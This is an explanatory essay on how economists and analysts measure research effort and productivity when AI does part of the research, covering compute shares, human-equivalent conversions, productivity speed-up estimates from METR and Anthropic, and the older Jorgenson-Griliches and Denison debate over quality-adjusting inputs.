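The shares are not strictly comparable. If final runs take 10% of a company's spending and keep chips twice as busy as experiments do, they account for 18% of its operations. The Olmo 3 figure also leaves out 4.9 million hours on an older type of chip that the team used to generate training data. Morrison and colleagues list those hours separately because hours on the two types of chip are not equivalent.

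Their results also show that the division changes over time. Experiments and other development work took about half of the computing power in the team's previous project and 82% in Olmo 3. They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the chip time in the first and largest stage but more than 91% in every stage of post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. If total computing power had tripled between the projects, the amount used for development would have grown almost fivefold. In that case, an analyst who tracked only the total would have missed much of the growth in research effort, and one who tracked only the published models would have missed even more.

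In these accounts, "training" can mean adjusting the parameters of any model, or only of the models that a team keeps. In the Moshi research, about 90% of the computing power went to training in the first sense, and the rest to testing. Less than 4% went to training the models that the team kept.

### AI workers in the accounts

Inference is also hard to separate from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computing as running a finished model. This step used 87% of the energy in the last stages of training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, while the chips that did the learning were idle about three-quarters of the time. A company that counted all inference as the work of AI researchers would include a lot of ordinary training.

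A figure from OpenAI avoids this problem by covering only one kind of work. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's announcement of a new model on 9 July, reports that coding's share of its research computing rose 100-fold over six months. Over the same period, internal token use by AI agents grew about 22-fold. The company added that measures of adoption do not by themselves measure research progress.

OpenAI didn't give the starting or final share. A share cannot exceed 100%, so coding must have started at 1% of research compute or less, and it may still have been small in July. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would fit the statement as well as a rise from 0.5% to 50%.

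The computing behind the share probably grew more than 100-fold, because the total was growing too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research compute grew at that rate, it rose 1.7-fold in six months, and the part for coding rose about 170-fold. That is nearly eight times the growth in agents' tokens. The models may have come to use more computing per token, or the two figures may cover different work, since OpenAI also mentions growing use in sales, marketing and finance. Either way, an analyst could not substitute growth in tokens for growth in computing power.

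Adding the operations used by AI workers to those used by experiments assumes that an extra operation is worth the same in either use. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, provides some evidence on how far one can replace the other. When Anthropic's Opus 5.0 used more inference compute, its research produced larger gains. In one version of the test, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. A laboratory short of chips for experiments could therefore get more from each experiment by letting AI think about it for longer.

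The gains may run out quickly, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. So early in a project, an operation used to run an agent can be worth more than one used in an experiment, but later it can be worth much less.

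Economic models don't yet provide a rule for combining these uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, treats computing power as the chips on which AI researchers run, and leaves a full account of its other roles to future work.

### Computing power in other sciences

Outside AI research, computing is usually a small part of the budget. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that American universities spent about 4% of their direct research budgets on equipment and software of all kinds. The share was about 6% in science and engineering as a whole, 14% in chemistry, and 15% in physics and materials science.

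Suppose a laboratory spends 6% of its budget on computing and then gets ten times as much computing power, with everything else unchanged. If computing is weighted by that share, the laboratory's research effort rises by about 15%. A count of operations would show effort rising tenfold, and research productivity would appear to collapse even if the laboratory's results improved.

Besiroglu and colleagues expected AI to make other sciences more like AI research. They estimated from 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021 that research using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering was at the time. They calculated that American productivity growth could be about double its historical average if the method spread to all research. AI companies' spending has since confirmed that AI research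 relies heavily on computing. The forecast for other sciences depends on whether computing can take over a similar share of their work.

Later work on AI gave computing a smaller weight. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measured the American stock of computing power in operations per second and argued that physical units are easier to defend than money. The stock doubled about every two years, almost entirely because prices fell, while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years. They reconciled these growth rates by giving computing a weight of 0.2, based on the share of research organisations' income that does not go to employees. With that weight, growth of 35 log points a year in computing adds 7 log points a year to output, enough to double it in ten years.

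This calculation assumes that AI research used a constant fraction of the country's computing power, which became implausible in the 2010s. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Results on AI tests doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. The weight of 0.2 is also well below computing's share of the budget at today's AI companies.

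In many sciences, the limiting input is a particular instrument or a group of patients. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of the Diamond Light Source, a British facility that produces intense X-rays. The study found that nearby scientists published more after it opened than British scientists elsewhere. Computing power can help choose which samples to put in the beam, but it doesn't create more beam time. Medicine has an equivalent of the frontier experiment. If a drug needs a trial with 3,000 patients where 1,000 used to be enough, a hospital network that enrols the same number of patients as before can test only a third as many drugs, even if its computers are faster.

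## Can AI work be converted into a number of human researchers?

Counting operations shows how much computing power AI uses in research, but not how much research it gets done. Some analysts therefore restate AI's work as the number of people needed to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on how AI could speed up technological progress, measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution. An analyst could add that number to a headcount and use the sum in the idea production function. But people calculate this number in several ways, and the results for the same AI work can differ by a factor of 50.

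### Four ways to convert

The simplest conversion counts copies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* supposes that someone has invented an AI that can fully replace a human AI researcher. Total research labor is then:

L = H + AK/c

H is the number of human researchers, K is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the computing power needed to run one copy of the AI. A laboratory with 500 people and enough chips to run 1,000 copies counts as having 1,500 researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can run 2,000 copies, and the total rises to 2,500.

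MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same logic to growth rates. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and that the computing power available for inference grows 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies can grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI did 1% as much research as people in one year, at these rates it would do about a quarter as much as people the next year and almost six times as much the year after.

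This calculation works only for an AI that can do a researcher's whole job. If a system can write code but can't choose a good research question, c is undefined, because no amount of computing power makes the system equivalent to one researcher.

A formula from Cunningham and colleagues adjusts the count for capability:

N = K × C^γ

N is the effective number of AI researchers, C is the model's capability, and γ is the value of extra capability relative to extra copies. C is set to e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Estimates from a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Each additional point on the index then makes the same inference compute count as 16% to 35% more researchers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February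 2025, so a chip running the newer model counts as 11 to 120 times as many researchers.

That range is too wide to be much use, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. The formula also gives only relative numbers, so an analyst who wants a number of people must first decide how many people one particular model is worth.

Like the count of copies, this formula assumes that quantity can always make up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls that implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

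Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried this on records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. It estimated that AI reduced the time spent on tasks where they used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain, since someone who finishes AI-assisted tasks ten times faster probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

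The last approach values the work at what people would charge for it, much as national accountants sometimes value unpaid housework. Suppose AI does data cleaning that would take people 1,000 hours at $30 an hour, and statistical analysis that would take them 100 hours at $150 an hour. The work would take 1,100 human hours, but it is worth $45,000, which would pay for only 450 hours from a researcher who costs $100 an hour. Using prices corrects for differences in skill, but it relies on the assumption that somebody would have paid human rates for the work, which is often untrue.

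Some figures only look like human equivalents. In *Beyond headcount and human capital*, Shin (2026) multiplies the population of each of 144 countries by a measure of human capital, then by a factor between one and two for the country's readiness to use AI. Shin chose the upper limit of two to set the scale, so it does not estimate how much AI adds. Shin also warns against reading the result as a literal count of workers.

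### Why ten times faster is not ten times more

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. By a naive count, she now does 200 hours' worth of coding and 20 hours of other work, for a total of 220 hours instead of 40, or 5.5 times the effort.

But suppose every experiment needs one hour of coding and one hour of other work. An experiment used to take two hours and now takes 1.1, so she completes about 36 a week instead of 20, or 1.82 times as many. To achieve even this gain, she has to cut her coding from 20 hours a week to less than four. If she still coded for 20 hours, she would have enough code for 200 experiments but time to finish only 20. An analyst who used the naive count would see effort rise 5.5-fold and output rise 1.82-fold, and would conclude that research productivity had fallen by two-thirds.

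Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives the general formula for work with a constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's output rises, β is the share of time that the accelerated tasks took before AI, g is how many times faster they have become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. The formula assumes that researchers always divide their time in the best way, and it becomes U = g^β when σ = 1. The next table applies the formula to the researcher whose coding became ten times faster.

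| Elasticity, σ | Rise in output | Share of time spent coding | Rise in output if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.82-fold | 9% | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 24% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 50% | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5-fold | 91% | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 10-fold | 100% | No limit |

The naive count is correct if σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the researcher's other work, happens to be two. If coding were a perfect substitute for her other work, she would only code, and her output would rise tenfold. If σ is below one, her output cannot rise above a fixed limit, however fast coding becomes.

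The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used tasks of this kind to model economic growth. *Efficiency vs Capability* applies their model to AI research. It measures AI labor, X, in researcher-equivalents, and combines it with L human researchers. If AI can do a share α of all tasks, total research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

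This applies while α is below X/(L + X), AI's share of the total labor. Adding AI researchers to human ones, so that R = L + X, is valid only when AI can do at least that share of the tasks, because people and AI can then spread evenly over the work.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and enough AI for 900 researcher-equivalents. Simple addition gives 1,000 researchers, which is correct if AI can do at least 90% of the tasks. With the paper's baseline elasticity of 0.61, the laboratory has the equivalent of about 840 researchers if AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, 420 if it can do half and 200 if it can do a quarter. When AI can do half, even unlimited AI would raise the total to only about 590. The elasticity is uncertain, and over the paper's range of zero to 0.83, the estimate of 420 ranges from 200 to 530.

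The number of human researchers that AI adds therefore depends on how many people already work in the laboratory. When AI can do half the tasks, the 900 AI researcher-equivalents add the equivalent of about 320 researchers to a staff of 100, but the full 900 to a staff of 900.

To use the formula, an analyst must know what share of research tasks AI can do, and no complete list of tasks exists. Epoch AI has drafted a first version for AI companies, rating more than 60 tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. An average of these ratings would be a poor measure of effort, because a few tasks rated zero could delay all the others. Anthropic staff have sorted the company's model research into 378 categories and weighted each by working time, but the company published only the totals.

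*Efficiency vs Capability* instead infers the growth of the automated share from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The estimate assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. This is a strong simplification, because a model may fail at a short task that requires judgment and succeed at a long one that is easy to check.

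### Old prices or new ones?

AI changes the price of the tasks it takes over, so the human-equivalent count also depends on which year's prices an analyst uses. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, and half of their work is coding. AI then takes over the coding and produces ten times as much code at 2% of the old cost per line, while 50 people continue to do the other work.

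At the old human price, the code is worth 10 × $5 million, or $50 million, so the AI counts as 500 researchers. At the current price, the same code is worth $1 million, so the AI counts as ten.

The total is just as sensitive to the choice of prices. At old prices, the laboratory's work has grown from $10 million to $55 million, a factor of 5.5. At current prices, this year's work costs $6 million and last year's would cost $5.1 million, so effort has grown by only 18%. If the price of code fell to zero, AI would add nothing to the count at current prices, even if the laboratory could not operate without it.

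Using old prices overstates the gain because this values even the least useful code at what code was worth when people wrote only the most useful parts. Current prices give too low a figure, since they apply the price of the least useful code to all of it. If the laboratory minimizes its costs, the true figure lies in between. A fiftyfold fall in price that leads to ten times as much code implies an elasticity of about 0.6, at which research effort rises about 2.1-fold. Statisticians often take the geometric mean of the old-price and current-price figures, which is 2.5 here.

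The share-weighted index, which weights inputs by their current cost shares, also shrinks the gain in the capability-adjusted count. If AI workers account for 5% of a laboratory's research budget, the 11- to 120-fold gain from 16 points of capability raises total effort by only about 13% to 27%. This calculation assumes the share stays at 5%, which is doubtful for such a large change.

Much of what researchers do with AI would not have been worth the time it takes to do by hand. According to Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*, 27% of the engineers' Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, such as optional data dashboards. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long it would have taken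 without AI, the week's work comes to 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic appears 3.9 times as fast. But the academic did not think the website was worth 120 hours, or it would already exist. The choice to build it with AI shows only that it was worth at least four hours.

### How much faster does AI make researchers?

In the next table, estimates of the gain from AI range from a factor of 1.04 to 8. The lowest come from a randomized trial by METR, which Dubach summarizes in a blog post. A survey by METR (2026) and an Anthropic staff poll that Cunningham and colleagues cite give higher figures. The highest comes from a count of code at Anthropic that Kwa analyzed.

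| Evidence | Period | Factor | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial (Dubach) | Late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | Speed on a given task, with and without AI |
| Survey, value (METR) | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Value of a person's work, with and without AI |
| Survey, speed (METR) | Early 2026 | 3 | Time that the same tasks would take without AI |
| Anthropic staff poll (Cunningham and colleagues) | Early 2026 | About 4 | Staff members' estimates of their own gain |
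| Anthropic code (Kwa) | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Code merged per person per day, compared with 2021–2024 |

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. In one question, it asked directly for a human-equivalent count, the number of copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, that their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected the answers about value to be lower than those about speed, because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. They were lower, but METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

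These answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, reported the smallest ones. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The figure of four comes from a poll of 130 people on Slack, an office messaging service, which Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The same document put the effect on the company's overall progress at well short of a doubling. The two statements can both be true, since research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

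overall speed-up = (speed-up of labor)^0.55 × (growth of computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, though, a fourfold speed-up of labor still gives an overall speed-up of 2.1. Either the staff overestimated their gain or labor matters less than this rule assumes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside party survey AI companies' employees, and would give most weight to people who understand exactly how each question defines a gain. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

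Kwa's analysis starts from output instead of opinion. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity σ is one, eight times as much code implies a gain of √8, or 2.83. The gain hardly depends on σ, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. When tasks are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make coding about 23 times faster, which would free much of their time for other work. When tasks are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so making it about five times faster is enough. Fixed proportions are impossible here, because the amount of code could then have at most doubled.

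The amount of code is therefore a better starting point than the speed of coding, as long as a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the gain to about two. Kwa adds that people may write code because they enjoy doing it with AI, and considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

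Randomized trials measure the effect of AI directly instead of asking people to imagine working without it. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced software developers could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The follow-up in late 2025 had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. These estimates are probably too low because the study was likely to miss the tasks where AI helps most. Many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

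METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once, according to its explanation quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) now plans shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, alongside questionnaires and data on how developers use AI. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure speed on tasks that developers had already chosen, so it would miss the optional dashboards and any valuable project that only AI makes possible.

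METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

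If AI alone raised the pace 1.8-fold, Greenblatt's rule implies that it multiplied research labor by 2.9, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The range of 1.3 to 3 would imply a multiplier between 1.5 and 5.7. The rule is a reasonable way to check the other figures, but an economist couldn't use it to measure research productivity. It infers effort from output, so dividing output by that effort would only return the productivity the rule assumed.

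### Research without people

A speed-up factor describes people working with AI, so counting AI agents as researchers requires separate evidence of what they can do alone. Their ability varies enormously between tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, such as making a program run faster, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. The amount of human work a model is equivalent to therefore depends on the task, and could be a week for one task and nothing for another.

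Partial success is also hard to convert. Suppose a laboratory asks a model to invent a training method as good as one that people have found, and the model's method achieves 15% of the human method's gain. The first part of a gain may be far easier to find than the rest, so the model has not necessarily done 15% of a researcher's job. If a person could have found that 15% in an afternoon, the model's work is equivalent to an afternoon of human research. A thousand copies of the model might get no further than one if the full gain depends on an idea that the model would never have.

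*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An analyst who counted human hours would credit the agents with all of that engineering, while one who asked how many researchers would have made the same contribution might give them no credit.

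## Does better AI count as more research effort or as more productive research?

A human-equivalent count treats a better AI model as a larger number of researchers, but it is also reasonable to treat it as more productive research. Suppose a laboratory does all its research with AI, and a new model produces twice as many results on the same chips. A statistician can attribute the extra output either to twice as much research effort, because the AI worker improved, or to the same effort at twice the productivity.

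If AI workers account for only 20% of the laboratory's costs, doubling their quality adds about 0.2 × 69 = 14 log points to output. The choice between counting better AI as more effort or as more productive research affects only those 14 log points. The choice matters more as AI takes a larger share of research budgets.

### The case for each answer

Statisticians already count skilled labor as more than unskilled labor. A laboratory that replaces 100 trainees with 100 experienced scientists has more research labor, even though its headcount hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that replaces a weak model with a strong one has more AI labor.

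Counting the improvement as effort also makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose better AI lets a chemistry laboratory test twice as many compounds, but the laboratory discovers only as many useful ones as before. Each discovery now takes twice as much searching. An analyst who leaves the better AI out of effort will report constant productivity and miss that useful compounds have become harder to find.

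The argument for counting better AI as more productive research is that effort should measure what society gives up. The laboratory with the new model used the same chips, electricity and staff as before, so it took nothing extra from hospitals or factories. Getting twice the results from the same resources is what people ordinarily mean by higher productivity. Funders also need to know about this gain, because their next million dollars will buy twice as much research as the last million did.

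The two sides disagree only about improvements that the laboratory doesn't pay for. If the new model needs twice as many chips, or costs twice as much as an older model that is still on sale, both sides can agree that the laboratory is using more resources.

### An older dispute about machines

Economists had the same argument about factories in the 1960s. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed that total factor productivity would barely grow if statisticians measured inputs and outputs accurately. Using simple counts of workers and capital, they estimated that output in the American private economy grew by 3.49% a year from 1945 to 1965 and productivity by 1.60%. After they corrected prices, adjusted for workers' education and allowed for machines running longer hours, almost all of the productivity growth disappeared.

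They argued that simple counts add up things that are not alike. For example, a factory that switches to better coal may get more heat from the same number of tons. If a statistician measures fuel in tons, the factory appears to do more with the same input. Measuring fuel by heat content removes this error.

Jorgenson and Griliches required such adjustments to rest on independent evidence, such as the relative prices of different machines. If a statistician infers that machines are 5% better because output rose by an unexplained 5%, productivity growth disappears by definition. They also agreed that an advance that costs nothing counts as productivity growth.

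The dispute had practical consequences because the US government's Office of Business Economics was planning to publish official measures of inputs. If Jorgenson and Griliches were right, nearly all postwar American growth had come from more and better inputs. In 1969 the office published a long critique, *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, by the economist Edward Denison, who thought that new knowledge and better organization had contributed much more than Jorgenson and Griliches had found. He estimated that productivity had added 1.37 percentage points a year to growth between 1950 and 1962, compared with 0.30 by their method.

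More than half of the gap came from the adjustment for longer machine hours. Jorgenson and Griliches had data on electric motors in factories and assumed that the use of all other capital and land, including houses and farmland, had grown at the same rate. This added 0.58 points a year to input growth. Denison calculated that applying the data only to the machines they covered would have added about 0.03. Some of the increase might also have been counted twice. If machines ran longer because a factory had hired more mechanics, the labor input already included those mechanics.

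Denison also objected in principle to counting better designs as more capital. Suppose a factory replaces a lathe with one that costs the same but works faster because an engineer had a good idea. Counting the new lathe as more capital gives investment the credit for the engineer's idea. Denison wanted to attribute to capital whatever people could change by investing more, and to knowledge whatever they could change by learning more. He pointed out that Jorgenson and Griliches favored counting better designs as more capital but had not done so.

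Both sides, however, counted better-educated workers as more labor and estimated that rising education had improved the American workforce by 0.75% a year.

Economists later mostly accepted that inputs should be adjusted for quality where there was good evidence, but found that these adjustments could not explain all productivity growth. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reviewed the criticisms and still sympathized with the main argument of the 1967 paper. Meanwhile, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, adopted a price index for computers that adjusts for features such as speed and memory. Relative to other business prices, computers in 1988 cost 4% of what they had in 1973.

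Denison, Hulten and colleagues debated that index in *Panel Discussion*. Denison complained that it measured what a computer could do but ignored the other inputs it needed. If two new computers each do twice the work of the old one, but one needs half as much labor and the other needs twice as much, the index counts them as the same amount of capital. A test score for an AI model has the same weakness. Two models may solve the same number of problems even if one needs a scientist to check every answer.

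Charles Hulten, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued that both sides were right, but about different questions. The method of Jorgenson and Griliches measures how much more a given set of inputs can produce because of new technology. Denison wanted to know how much growth happens because of new technology. That figure is larger, because new technology raises incomes, people invest part of the extra income in more machines, and those machines raise output again. In the simplest case, the relation is:

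growth caused by technology = growth of total factor productivity ÷ labor's share of income

If labor earns two-thirds of income, total factor productivity growth of 1% a year causes growth of 1.5%. If automation reduced labor's share to a fifth, the same 1% would cause growth of 5%. The difference between the two answers therefore grows as machines do more of the work.

### When the improvement comes from another industry

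Most laboratories that use AI did not develop it. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar case in their study of computer chips, where a discovery in materials science might help chipmakers. The chipmakers would benefit from the discovery, but their measured research effort would not include the work behind it, so their research productivity would appear higher.

Suppose a biology laboratory spends $10 million a year and graduates earn $100,000, so it has 100 effective researchers. It spends $1 million of its budget on AI, which gives AI a weight of 10%. AI companies then cut the price of AI work to a tenth, and the laboratory gets ten times as much for the same $1 million. A tenfold increase is 230 log points, so effort rises by 0.1 × 230 = 23 log points, or 26%. Suppose the laboratory's findings also rise by 26%.

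Under wage-deflated spending, the laboratory still has 100 researchers and has become 26% more productive. Under quality-adjusted effort, it has the equivalent of 126 researchers, and their productivity hasn't changed. The first result helps a university predict what its biology budget will achieve. The second is better evidence about biology, because it shows that findings take as much work as before and that the work became cheaper because of the AI industry.

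Thomas Rymes, an economist at Carleton University, explained to Denison and colleagues how this kind of adjustment moves productivity growth between industries. When statisticians adjust computers for quality, firms that use computers appear to have more capital and slower productivity growth, while computer makers appear to have more output and faster productivity growth. But if computers improved because of better semiconductors, adjusting the semiconductors for quality moves the gain to the semiconductor industry, and it can then move further back to the suppliers of chips and ceramics. A biology laboratory's productivity gain could likewise move to an AI company and then partly to a chipmaker.

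Rymes preferred a measure that traces every input back to the work and saving that produced it. Under that measure, a faster fall in the computer price index leaves productivity growth essentially unchanged for firms that use computers.

Bloom and colleagues could set such spillovers aside because they found research productivity falling, and help from other industries would have made the fall look smaller unless that help had declined over the period. They had no evidence that it had. This reasoning doesn't work for a study that finds research productivity rising in the AI era, because cheap AI from other industries could be responsible for the whole increase.

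### AI research improves its own input

In AI research, the output also improves the input. Researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips do more AI work, including more AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this into its measure of effective compute, which is the amount of research labor that a laboratory's chips can supply:

effective compute = efficiency of the AI × number of chips

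If a model writes better code at the same cost, the paper treats the improvement as higher efficiency, so it counts as more AI researchers. (Other writers use "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.)

This can make measured productivity fall while progress speeds up. Take the idea production function Ȧ/A = θA^(−β)I^λ, and suppose AI does all the research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and Z a fixed number of chips. If doubling A doubles the research that each chip can do, quality-adjusted effort is I = AZ, and the growth rate is:

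Ȧ/A = θ × Z^λ × A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Dividing the growth rate by effort, AZ, gives research productivity:

(Ȧ/A) ÷ (AZ) = θ × Z^(λ−1) × A^(λ−β−1)

This falls as A rises if λ − β is less than one, which is true whenever λ is at most one and β is above zero. The next table shows an example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, starting from growth of 50 log points a year.

| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
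|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, log points a year | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| Quality-adjusted effort | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Productivity per unit of quality-adjusted effort | 100 | 71 | 50 |
| Productivity per chip | 100 | 141 | 200 |

Both productivity figures are correct. Ideas are getting harder to find, so each unit of AI work achieves less. But the supply of AI work grows faster than the difficulty, so the laboratory makes faster progress with the same chips. Someone who saw only productivity per unit of AI work might wrongly conclude that AI progress was running out, while someone who saw only productivity per chip might wrongly conclude that ideas were getting easier to find.

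The problem is worse if the measures of input and output come from the same evidence. Analysts usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency, so they estimate it as the part of the rise in AI capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate total factor productivity. If an analyst uses the same rise in capability to decide how much better AI has become at research, past output enters the effort figure directly. In the extreme case, the analyst would set the quality of AI so that it explained all the progress, and research productivity would be constant by definition. Jorgenson and Griliches's condition applies here too, so an adjustment for AI quality needs separate evidence, such as prices or trials on research tasks.

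Even without this problem, unexplained progress may not come from research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help a company only as far as its training compute allows. If the company already has better algorithms than it has the chips to use, buying more chips will raise its measured algorithmic efficiency even if its researchers have found nothing new.

### How to count a gain only once

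Part of an improvement can be counted as effort and part as productivity if the two parts are different gains. Suppose a laboratory's output rises by 50 log points. Tests and prices indicate that better AI contributed 35, and the scientists' improved planning of experiments contributed the other 15. Effort then grew by 35 and productivity by 15. Reporting that effort grew by 35 and productivity by 50 would count the AI's contribution twice and imply that output grew by 85.

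Double counting can also happen entirely within the measure of effort. Denison warned that if newer machines were better because they could run for longer hours, adjusting for both quality and hours would count the same gain twice. Suppose, similarly, that a new algorithm halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, and the laboratory runs twice as many copies. The number of copies already reflects the gain, so an analyst who also counts each copy as twice as good because the algorithm is twice as efficient will record four times the effort instead of twice.

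Forecasts of self-sustaining AI progress face a harder version of this problem. The test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is:

return to research × response of effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the next rises by 1%. If the product of the responses is above one, AI progress can speed up without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the last term at about 6.5. Research effort would then have to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to meet this test. They calculate a rise of about 9% per point from the fourfold gain in the Anthropic staff poll, which they consider an overestimate.

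Better AI counts as effort here because the middle term measures how much it raises effort. Growth in effort is also the denominator of the return to research, so it must include better AI there too. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 110 log points in a year, while more staff and chips raise effort by 90 log points and better AI raises it by 20. The return is 110 ÷ 110 = 1. If the analyst leaves better AI out of the denominator, the return appears to be 110 ÷ 90 = 1.22, and the required rise in effort falls from 15% to 13%. The same improvement in AI then increases both the first and middle terms.

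Cunningham and colleagues do not adjust AI workers for quality when they calculate the growth in research effort. This probably makes little difference to their estimate, because the measure of algorithmic progress they use dates from 2024, when AI did little research. The omission will matter more for later years.

The answer could already matter for *Efficiency vs Capability*. The paper finds that AI efficiency grew by 92 log points a year, and it uses laboratory staff, which grew by 86 log points a year, as a proxy for research effort. The ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of one for one of the paper's two conditions for self-sustaining progress. If better AI had added only 10 log points a year to effort, effort would have grown by 96 log points a year and the ratio would be 0.96.

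### How did older statistics treat computers and other tools?

Laboratories have bought better tools for decades, so a comparison of the AI era with the past has to treat AI as the older statistics treated computers, software and DNA sequencing machines. In most of their case studies, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending deflated by wages. If a new sequencing machine reads ten times as much DNA as its predecessor for the same price, measured effort does not change, and any extra discoveries count as higher research productivity. The long declines in research productivity that they reported therefore occurred despite the gains from better tools.

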